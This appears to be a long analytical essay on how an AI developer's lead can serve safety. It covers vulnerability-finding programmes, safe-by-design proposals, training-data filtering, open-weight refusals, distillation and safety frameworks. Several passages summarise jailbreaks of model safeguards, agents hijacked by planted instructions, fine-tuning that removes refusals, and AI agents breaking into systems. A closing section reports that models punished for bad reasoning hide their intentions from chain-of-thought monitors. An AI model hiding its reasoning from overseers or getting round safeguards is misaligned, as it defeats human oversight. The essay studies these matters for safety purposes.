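The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic publicity move. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also noted that almost nothing had been patched and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the data. He had pointed out in May that GPT-5.5 was comparable and that a smaller, cheaper model could do as well with more help from its user.

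AISI's tests support him on how quickly others caught up, but they also show that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete either simulated attack. The tests measure how well a model carries out an attack, so they don't show which model finds the most flaws. Anthropic defends its secrecy by saying that publishing details before users have updated their software would put them at risk. Its ledger contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets anyone check later that Anthropic has not altered the description. The fingerprints are a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic invents findings afterwards, but they can't show whether a flaw matters.

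VulnCheck's evidence that Claude overrates severity is more damaging. Among the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Overrated flaws waste maintainers' time because maintainers have to study a report before they can set it aside.

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings checked by outside firms were real, because the ledger lists about 1,650 duplicates. The definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) resolve most of this doubt. A finding counts as real even if somebody already knew about it or the maintainer will not fix it, so the rate does not measure how many findings are new or useful. "Duplicate" in the ledger means that Anthropic found the same flaw twice, so the duplicates do not support VulnCheck's inference that others were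 finding the flaws first. The 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for that inference.

The duplicates may be mildly encouraging, because early access protects people only if attackers' models would find the same flaws that defenders fixed. Repeated scans by Claude models often found the same flaw, which suggests that such models don't pick at random from an endless supply. A model from another company might still find different flaws.

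VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks could also be rare because maintainers fixed the flaws in time. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many similar flaws attackers used in software that nobody had scanned. Anthropic had not answered *Infosecurity Magazine*'s questions about VulnCheck's analysis by the time the magazine published its article.

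### Which other dangers have defenders

Anthropic expects other abilities to help both attackers and defenders, as cybersecurity skills do. But early access helps defenders only if the inventor can identify them, the model can help them build a defence, and they can put it in place within a few months. Software meets these conditions better than most fields, but even there, putting defences in place in time has been hard.

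Biology partly meets these conditions. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers' orders, and a capable model could help them find gaps in those checks. There are few such companies and each controls its own software, so they resemble Mozilla more than a volunteer project. Vaccines take much longer. Britain authorised the first widely tested coronavirus vaccine almost eleven months after the new virus's genetic sequence was published in 2020, and most people waited months more for a dose. A short head start might be enough to produce a promising vaccine design, but not to protect a population.

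Institutions can adapt to fraud faster than their customers can. A bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and one bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Political persuasion is harder to defend against, because no single group maintains people's beliefs and a defender with early access would have nothing comparable to patch.

Early access can also help defend against AI systems that act without permission. Patching a flaw prevents an AI agent from exploiting it, whether the agent is acting on its own initiative or working for a criminal. This is a reason to include companies that host other people's data and models among the first defenders. The patch doesn't change the agent's aims, so the agent may look for another way in.

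## Building safety into the first version

Besides helping defenders, the inventor can work on the AI system itself by choosing a design that is easier to control, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, rewarding good behaviour in training, or putting filters around the finished product. The table lists these options from the deepest change to the shallowest, with rough time estimates for a large laboratory.

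| Where the safety sits | What the inventor does | Time needed | Performance lost | How easily someone with the weights can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | Builds a system whose structure limits what it does | Years | Unknown, possibly a lot | Often easily, if the safeguard is a separate part |
| Training data | Removes texts on chosen subjects before training | Days or weeks, plus months if it has to retrain | Little outside those subjects | With difficulty, in the best results so far |
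| Training objective | Rewards the behaviour it wants, usually after the main training | Weeks to a few months | Little, apart from some needless refusals | Easily |
| Added filters | Checks requests and answers with separate programs | Weeks | Some computing power and some blocked legitimate requests | At once, because the filters are not in the weights |

The deepest safeguards are not always the hardest to remove, as the design proposals show.

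### LeCun's guardrails

Developers mostly wait until after the main training to teach language models to avoid harmful answers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", as he put it in a lecture (LeCun, 2024). Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the six modules of his objective-driven architecture. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how each possible action would change it. A cost module scores the predicted states, and an actor searches for the actions that lead to the lowest score. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the rest for the task.

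In slides from an earlier lecture, LeCun (2023) divides the score into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which never change. In simplified form, the system chooses the sequence of actions that minimises

total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

over the states that the world model predicts. The system makes this calculation before it acts, so a user cannot simply talk it out of its guardrails.

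The result depends on the size of the penalties and the accuracy of the predictions. Suppose a delivery robot gains 10 points by cutting through a crowd, and the guardrail subtracts 1,000 points for injuring somebody. If the world model predicts a 0.5% chance of injury, the expected penalty is 5 points and the robot goes through the crowd. If the true chance is 5%, the expected penalty should have been 50 points and the robot should have gone round. Better prediction would fix this case, but Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a system is safe. Errors in what the system observes, remembers or carries out can also lead to unsafe decisions.

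The main objection is that nobody knows how to write the guardrails for a very capable system. *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* points out that the system is an optimiser by design, and that many simple costs, such as a penalty for human pain, seem to lead straight to catastrophe. A powerful system could reduce pain by keeping everyone sedated. Fixing the guardrails in advance stops the system from changing them, but it also makes any mistakes in them permanent. The guardrails also depend on parts of LeCun's design that are learned. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, every module except the actor and the built-in part of the cost is a trained neural network. Even a perfect rule against hurting people does nothing if the perception module fails to recognise a person.

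Parts of the design exist. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from more than a million hours of video. Robot arms used it to plan how to pick up and move objects, by searching for actions that would bring the scene closer to a picture of the goal. These experiments tested the world model and the task objective but not the guardrails. Anyone with such a system on their own computer could delete the guardrail term and keep the rest, so the design protects against accidents better than against misuse.

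### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues would rather not build a system that pursues goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. The system would estimate how likely something is, and people would decide what to do about it.

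Researchers could use the Scientist AI to speed up science, including work on building smarter AI safely. It could also check an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself. The agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the developer would block anything above a set limit. The limit would have to be very low, because an agent that took a million actions a day, each with a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, would be expected to take 100 harmful actions a day.

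Even a system that only predicts can influence the world. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a bank run, and a system rewarded for correct forecasts might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore proposes a training objective that does not depend on interacting with the real world. It also suggests limiting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

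The strongest objection to Scientist AI is commercial. Customers increasingly pay for AI that acts, so a developer that sells only predictions gives up much of the market. Others can also turn a good predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer, so predicting stays separate from acting only while a careful developer controls the system. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, but no full-scale version appears to be in public use.

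### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, argue that developers should show in advance that a system will stay within set limits. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which relies on three components. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof, a limit on the probability of failure or a comparable assurance.

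For an insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how each dose changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might require that the chance of a dangerous fall stays below one in a million per day. The world model can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification. Where there is uncertainty, it should allow for more outcomes than are really possible, so that the guarantee is conservative.

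But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right about everything that matters. If *e* is the failure rate that the verifier allows and *w* is the chance that the world model has left out something important, then

chance of failure ≤ *e* + *w*

If *e* is one in a million and *w* is 1%, the sum is still about 1%. For an insulin pump, years of medical data can make *w* small. An AI that advises governments or writes software for strangers would need a model of how people respond, and nobody can reliably build one. The approach therefore limits a system to tasks that somebody has modelled well, and a general assistant would lose a lot of performance. A user with the weights could also run the system without the verifier.

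In early 2026, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* still presented a vision for the next generation of agents, which would use learned world models that a verifier can analyse. It cited some progress, including simplified models with measurable error and ways to improve a learning system's behaviour while guaranteeing safety. Britain's research agency ARIA has also funded the approach through a £59 million programme. These are useful steps towards safer controllers for particular machines, but an inventor could not turn them into a safety guarantee for a frontier model within a few months.

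### Byrnes on reward functions and lead time

Steven Byrnes focuses on the kind of invention that a small group might make. According to Shapira's interview with him, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects language models to plateau before they become truly dangerous and the real threat to come from "brain-like" AI that uses actor-critic reinforcement learning. In such a system, an actor proposes actions and a critic predicts how much reward they will bring. A reward function then scores the outcome, and the critic uses the score to correct its predictions. Over time, the system comes to pursue whatever the critic has learned to expect reward from.

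According to Byrnes, the human hypothalamus and brainstem provide a reward function that covers things like food, pain and the company of others. The programmers of a brain-like AI would have to write their own, and their choice would largely determine what the AI ends up pursuing. Byrnes thinks the obvious choices are dangerous because they depend only on outward behaviour. If programmers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to lie without getting caught. He is looking for a reward function that also depends on what the system is thinking, and he studies human kindness and the wish for approval as possible models.

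A reward function of this kind has to recognise a thought such as "this person is suffering" inside a network that has formed its own concepts. Nobody has shown how to do that reliably, and there is no brain-like AI to test the idea on. Byrnes may also be wrong about language models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used language models, so a large laboratory already has safety problems to solve.

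Byrnes's view of how quickly AI could advance matters even if it is only partly right. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) recalls a scenario common among safety researchers a decade or two ago, in which a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. He still takes this seriously for a new kind of AI. Language models were useful early because they imitate human writing, but a system that has to work everything out for itself may achieve little until its learning algorithm is nearly right. After that, it may need only a few more improvements to surpass people.

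If so, the deadline depends on how fast the system improves, not on rivals. A group could be two years ahead of everyone else and still have only weeks between the first clear sign of success and a system too dangerous to run. The small group in the earlier example needed three months to recognise what it had, so a system that took two months to become superintelligent would do so before the group had finished its tests. The group could pause and use the rest of its lead, but only if it noticed what was happening in time.

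The transformer gives good reason to doubt such a fast jump. Google researchers published it in 2017, and turning it into products like ChatGPT took years of engineering and far larger training runs. A new method might need the same. But Byrnes's forecast concerns an algorithm that nobody has seen, so we can't rule out a fast jump based on past methods. A group that thinks it has found such an algorithm should decide on the reward function and how to stop the system before its first large trial.

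### Leaving knowledge out

Filtering training data is much better supported by evidence than any of the design proposals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological weapons. The researchers used a quick search for listed terms to find suspicious documents. One version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of the main training documents. Another used a small language model to review some of them and restore the harmless ones.

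The researchers measured knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. They had to fix this test first, because a model could get 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right by picking the longest of four answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on a stricter version in which they could not compare the possible answers. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

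The filtered models also resisted later tampering. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted tampering for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as long as the other safeguards in the study. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much text in absolute terms. It is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion tokens used in the models' original training.

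Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips and used less than 1% of the computing power for training. The share should be smaller for larger models, because filtering takes computing power in proportion to the amount of text, while training takes it in proportion to the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. With the same text and filter, the share would fall below 0.1% for a model ten times as large.

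These models were small, however, and could not compete with other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions are also weak evidence of whether someone could use a model to cause real harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody gave it along with a question, and that filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs to know something about harmful behaviour to avoid it. Filtering can therefore keep a model from learning about a subject, but it does not make the model pursue what its developers intend.

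Filtering training data also suits biology better than cybersecurity. Few customers need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but a model that had never seen a software flaw would be a poor programmer. Removing the knowledge that helps cyber attackers would therefore remove much of what the inventor sells. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer with private weights could let trusted users consult a separate database of sensitive material. This would fit well with early access for defenders.

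The Arc Institute, a research organisation, applied the same idea to genetics. It left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA whose weights it published in 2025. In the developers' own tests, Evo 2 did very badly on such viruses, as intended. Outside researchers later found that modifying the published model could undo much of this effect. Filtering that worked on text in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore not work on other kinds of data, and a developer has to test each filter on its own model before relying on it to publish weights.

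### Training good behaviour and adding filters

Most developers shape behaviour through the training objective. People or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and further training makes the better-rated answers more likely. This takes weeks or a few months and reduces performance only slightly, but it seldom removes what the model learned earlier. *Deep Ignorance* tested a stronger method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing when the model is given harmful material. Circuit breaking initially worked about as well as filtering the training data, but it soon stopped working when the models were trained further, even on ordinary encyclopedia text.

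However, circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information that came with a question, which data filtering could not do. The models with both safeguards did best overall, though none withstood every combination of attacks. As a shortcut, the researchers also tried to confuse the model by adding false statements about biology to its training data. This failed, and in many cases the model's scores on the dangerous subjects rose.

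Developers can also change the training objective from the start. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues trained small language models to tell good text from bad throughout their main training. These models produced much less undesirable text than models that got the same feedback only at the end, and did about as well on other tasks. This fits with the finding that filtering doesn't work for general tendencies, since these models still saw the bad text but learned to treat it differently.

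Filters around the finished system are the quickest safeguard to build and repair. Fixing a gap in the training data would take much longer. But filters work only while the developer keeps the weights private, and even then users can find ways around them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, AISI took only hours to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards when it tested the model before its July 2026 release. OpenAI says it dealt with these before the public release.

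### Safe Superintelligence's single product

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with two partners in June 2024. SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" lab whose only product will be a safe superintelligence. It intends to improve capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Because it has nothing to sell in the meantime, it hopes to avoid the commercial pressure that pushes other companies to release early.

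The promise to keep safety ahead is hard to assess. It implies that SSI will slow its work on capabilities whenever safety falls behind, but in the statement SSI does not explain how it would measure either or who would decide to slow down. SSI has kept its methods almost completely secret. In August 2026, Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* noted that nobody outside SSI knew the system's architecture, how it was being trained or when it would be ready. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether SSI has built safety into the system yet, or whether it would do so through the design, the data or the objective.

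SSI has raised its money without a product so far. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, it had raised a reported $8 billion by October 2026, including $5 billion from Nvidia. The Nvidia deal also gives SSI roughly ten times as much computing power as before. SSI gave up a little of its secrecy by sharing some of its research with Nvidia.

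SSI has also come under commercial pressure. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary on Sutskever's November 2025 conversation with the podcaster, reports that SSI was considering an earlier product after all, partly because superintelligence might take a long time. Sutskever also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. The commentary warns that once a company has revenue, investors start judging it by that revenue. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, investors were pressing for a product by August 2026, and one of them said the first model would appear within days. Singh's account of the company two months later mentions no such release.

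Globes also reports speculation that SSI's model can change its own weights as it reads. SSI has not confirmed this, but Sutskever told Patel that the company's model would learn from deployment. Such a model would be harder to make safe in advance, because its developer could test only the version it released, and the model might later learn things the developer had left out of its training. SSI would need safeguards that keep working as the model changes, and neither data filtering nor a single round of safety training was designed for that.

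### Is it cheaper to build safety in early?

SSI's plan assumes that safety is easier to build in than to add later. The data filtering experiments and Korbak's experiments with early feedback support this for some kinds of safety.

But the computing power that added safeguards require is falling too. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its filters against jailbreaks increased the computing power needed to answer a question by about 24%. A year later it put the figure for a new version at about 1%. An inventor who adds a safeguard late can also aim it at problems that testing has found, instead of having to anticipate them.

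Suppose that building a safeguard in early takes *b* months, adding it later takes *a* months, and the chance of needing it is *p*. If both versions work equally well, building it in early saves time on average when

*b* < *p* × *a*

If filtering the data takes a week and retraining the model without the dangerous texts takes three months, filtering first saves time on average whenever the chance of needing it is above about 8%. A developer of a leading model should assume that the chance is higher than that for biological weapons. A new architecture that takes two years would fail the same test against almost any safeguard that a developer can add later in a few months. The case for the approaches of LeCun, Bengio, Dalrymple or Byrnes therefore depends on the belief that no added safeguard will work on a sufficiently capable system. That may be true, but if so, the inventor has to start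 years before it has a lead.

The inventor also has to choose the data before the main training run, when they may not yet know what the system will be able to do. Once the lead begins, a laboratory with one to three usable months can still improve the model's behaviour and add filters, but may not have time to train a new model from scratch. If testing reveals an unexpected danger, a laboratory that has kept its weights private can offer the first model behind filters while it trains a second one on better data.

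## Whether followers keep the first release's safety defaults

The safeguards in an inventor's first release protect only the people who use that release or who would otherwise be harmed by its misuse. After the lead ends, the technology's safety depends on what followers build. If they copy the safeguards along with the capability, a few months of work can influence the field for years.

A safety default is a measure that applies to a release unless someone removes it. It may be part of the product, such as a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon, or a company practice, such as testing for dangerous abilities before every release. A few defaults have spread to almost every developer, but others lasted only until users learned how to turn them off.

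### Four ways to catch up

What a follower inherits depends on how it reaches the capability.

| How the follower gets there | What comes with the capability | What the follower must add |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the original weights | Everything the developer trained into the model | Filters that ran on the developer's servers |
| Trains on the original's outputs (distillation) | Behaviour that appears in the outputs it collects | Behaviour it never asked about, and all filters |
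| Rebuilds from a paper | Nothing automatically, but instructions for whatever the paper describes | Every safeguard, including those in the paper |
| Invents independently | Nothing beyond what the whole field already does | Every safeguard |

Followers who run the original weights inherit the most safety defaults, but they can also change those weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on which the original repeated the Chinese government's position. Many people welcomed that change, but the same kind of retraining can remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

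A follower that works from a paper can choose which parts to copy. The students who built OpenGPT-2 closely followed OpenAI's description of its training data, but published the full-size model without a staged release like OpenAI's.

In practice, followers combine these routes, sometimes unintentionally. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied deliberately including OpenAI's output in the last phase of the main training. A company's model can therefore pick up some of a leader's habits from web text that the leader's products helped to write.

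### What makes a default worth keeping

A default tends to spread if it improves the product, if removing it costs more than keeping it, if buyers or laws demand it, or if it comes with a tool that everyone uses. The effect of these conditions depends partly on the route, as a simple comparison of costs shows.

Let *v* be the value that the default adds to the product, *d* the customers and fines that the follower would lose without it, and *c* the cost of keeping it, including lost performance. Someone who runs the original weights already has the default and would have to spend *r* to remove it. They keep it if

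*v* + *d* + *r* > *c*

A follower with its own model has nothing to remove. It has to spend *a* to add the default, and does so only if

*v* + *d* > *c* + *a*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that corporate customers worth $3 million insist on a set of refusals, and that the refusals drive away other customers worth $1 million. A company that runs the original weights would keep the refusals even if removing them were free, because it would lose more revenue without them. A company that had to spend $2.5 million training them into its own model would leave them out, because the training and the lost customers would together cost it $3.5 million. A free tool that cut the training expense to $500,000 would lower that total to $1.5 million and make the refusals worth including. An inventor can therefore encourage rivals to adopt its safeguards by making them cheaper to copy, though it can do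 little about what rivals' customers want.

### Training on human preferences

The most successful safety default so far came from OpenAI's alignment team. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model to predict these rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 on 31,000 more prompts, using the second model's predictions as the reward.

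The contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 got worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The gains in safety were more modest. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses when asked to be respectful, and it did no better on two tests of bias. The training also lowered scores on some standard language tests, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reversed most of this loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

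A rival with no interest in safety would still have wanted a method that made people prefer a small model's answers to those of a model a hundred times its size. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT in November 2022, and nearly every assistant since then has had some form of preference training. Researchers also made this training easier. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three newer methods. Direct preference optimisation learns from comparisons between answers without a separate reward model, and another method needs only a label that says whether an answer is good or bad. In the comparison above, *v* was large from the start and *a* kept falling.

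Followers copied the method but supplied their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues warned that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. DeepSeek also trained R1 to be helpful and harmless, but used its own standards. When American officials tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, the models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models.

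A safety measure that spreads because it makes models more useful also improves the followers' models, which is a problem for an inventor with a short lead. OpenAI helped its competitors build better products when it published the InstructGPT method, and this may have shortened its lead. Whether publishing it was good for safety overall depends on how much preference training reduces the most important dangers, and people in the field disagree about that.

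### Stable Diffusion's image filter

Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a filter against explicit images. The filter was a separate program that checked each finished picture and blacked it out if it matched a list of unwanted subjects. Anyone who ran the model on their own computer could leave the filter out, and many did.

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, found that the filter also worked badly for people who kept it. It was so poorly documented that the researchers had to reverse-engineer it. It looked for sexual content but ignored violence and gore, and they could easily get disturbing images past it. They recommended that developers document their safeguards fully so that others could improve them. An inventor who wants a default to spread should do the same, since followers will struggle to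 adopt something they can't understand.

The filter met only one of the four conditions. It came with a shared tool, because the most popular software library for running the model loaded it automatically. This kept the filter in place for people who had no reason to change the settings, including some companies that built services on the library. But the filter blocked some harmless pictures and improved none, deleting it took almost no effort, and no law required it at the time. It did nothing to stop the users it was meant for, who wanted explicit pictures.

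Stability AI then tried a deeper safeguard by removing explicit images from the training data of version 2.0. Many users complained and stayed with the earlier version, whose weights the company could not take back.

### Refusals in open-weight models

Refusals are a mixed case. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were processing.

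NIST published these results with a statement by the commerce secretary that American AI dominates, so they also served a political purpose. The results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's servers, because CAISI ran the weights itself rather than using the company's service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for these caveats to explain, and a criminal who downloads the weights bypasses those filters too.

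The results were more varied by July 2026, when CAISI examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The table summarises the findings of its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| What CAISI tested | How | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them |
| Building a working attack on a browser component | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
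| Sensitive questions about biology | A private set of questions | Answered more than American models, but fewer than other Chinese ones |
| Attempts to hijack it as an agent | The best of 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |

This pattern fits the conditions quite well. Companies that use a model as an agent want it to resist hijacking, because an attacker could turn a hijacked model against them. A developer loses few customers by refusing openly criminal requests, but it would lose more by refusing to build cyberattacks, since security professionals legally do this work every day. Few buyers care how a model handles questions about pathogens. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own, which suggests that its customers seldom ask for them.

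CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without any, as people get it when they run it themselves. The test therefore compares what users encounter, and does not show how thoroughly each developer trained its model to refuse.

For an inventor with a cyber capability, the result for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more worrying. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry them out. In one of ten attempts, it completed the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete, in April. Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best American models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. But only about three months after Mythos Preview's result, which had helped to justify Anthropic's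 caution, a model with published weights and no effective refusals in this area could reproduce it at least occasionally.

### What passes through distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using large-scale distillation to copy the abilities of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax held over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

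American companies add safeguards to their models, and Anthropic warned that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards." It did not report a test of this, and it traced the accounts to the three companies mainly through its own records. But its description of the requests makes the claim plausible. The laboratories mostly asked for coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Weapons don't come up in such material, so a model that learns from it gets no examples of Claude declining to help with one.

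DeepSeek's requests also show a follower choosing its own defaults. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use the alternatives to train its models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An inventor therefore can't count on distillers picking up a safeguard added after release, since they may have collected most of their data by then.

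In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", which raised the possibility that a model's character could pass to models trained on its output. They gave a model a trait, such as a love of a particular animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model on the sequences, and the second model sometimes acquired the same trait. If caution spread this way, a follower might inherit it by training on a leader's answers about any subject. But the effect appeared only when both models came from the same original model or closely related ones.

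Later work makes the effect look like an even weaker way for one model to inherit another's traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with small open-weight models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers. The trained models picked up the traits only when this set was neither too small nor too large, and not at all when the researchers trained all the weights.

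The standing instructions at the start of a conversation also mattered. Before training, one model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. It was then trained, with its usual standing instructions, on numbers from a model that favored wolves. Afterward, it named the wolf in up to 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instructions, but in only 12.9% when tested without any. With ChatGPT's instructions in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%, but it fell to 13% when the test had no instructions.

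A rival company starts from a different model, writes its own instructions and may well train all of its weights. Each of these differences makes subliminal learning less likely, so an inventor shouldn't rely on it to carry safety to followers. Hidden faults in the inventor's model are also unlikely to reach them this way. But a follower's model can still learn behaviour that is visible in the data. If the follower collects answers in which Claude refuses something, its model can learn to refuse by ordinary imitation, even if the two models are unrelated.

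### Making refusals harder to remove

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. Researchers have found that even fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken them. CAISI's testers used only prompts and did not alter the weights of GLM-5.2, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Some researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, which would raise *r* in the earlier comparison. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attempts to remove their safeguards, so that real attempts would take longer. Others then found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat this method. Filtering the training data, covered in the previous section, has held up better, though only on small models and for precise knowledge such as biology.

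OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the refusals from its gpt-oss models, so before publishing the weights in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger model for misuse itself and measured how dangerous the result was. This test doesn't make the refusals last longer, but a developer can use it to judge whether the model would be safe enough without them. That is more useful to know before publishing weights than how long the refusals will last.

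All of this work concerns people who start from the inventor's weights. However durable the original model's refusals are, they don't constrain a rival that trains its own model.

### Written safety frameworks

Practices can spread as well as product features. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards it must have in place if it finds them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The 16 included Zhipu, now called Z.ai, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot. By the end of 2025 about a dozen companies had published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

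A framework doesn't make a model more useful to its buyers, so frameworks must have spread for other reasons. Governments asked for them, first informally and then by law. California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it since January 2026, and the European Union also asks for one in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Frameworks also took little work to adopt. Once three leading companies had published theirs, a follower could use them as templates, and staff who changed employers took the idea with them.

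However, a company can copy the document without copying its most burdensome commitments. The frameworks have similar headings, but each company decides how dangerous a model must be before it has to act. A promise to pause is the commitment most likely to make a company lose its lead, and Anthropic, which started the practice of publishing these frameworks, dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026.

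The frameworks do have some effect. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, then limited who could use Astra's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI, a competitor, was still acting on a practice it had adopted almost three years earlier, long after any technical lead from 2023 had disappeared.

### Leaving the visible reasoning alone

A newer practice is to search a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes down, for signs that it is planning to cheat. In 2025 OpenAI found that punishing a model for bad thoughts can improve its behaviour in the short run, but that the model may then hide its intentions and continue to misbehave. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's advice to other developers not to put strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought. In July 2025, 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google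 DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere called for more work on monitoring AI reasoning and warned that developers could lose the ability to do it, Fortune (2025) reported.

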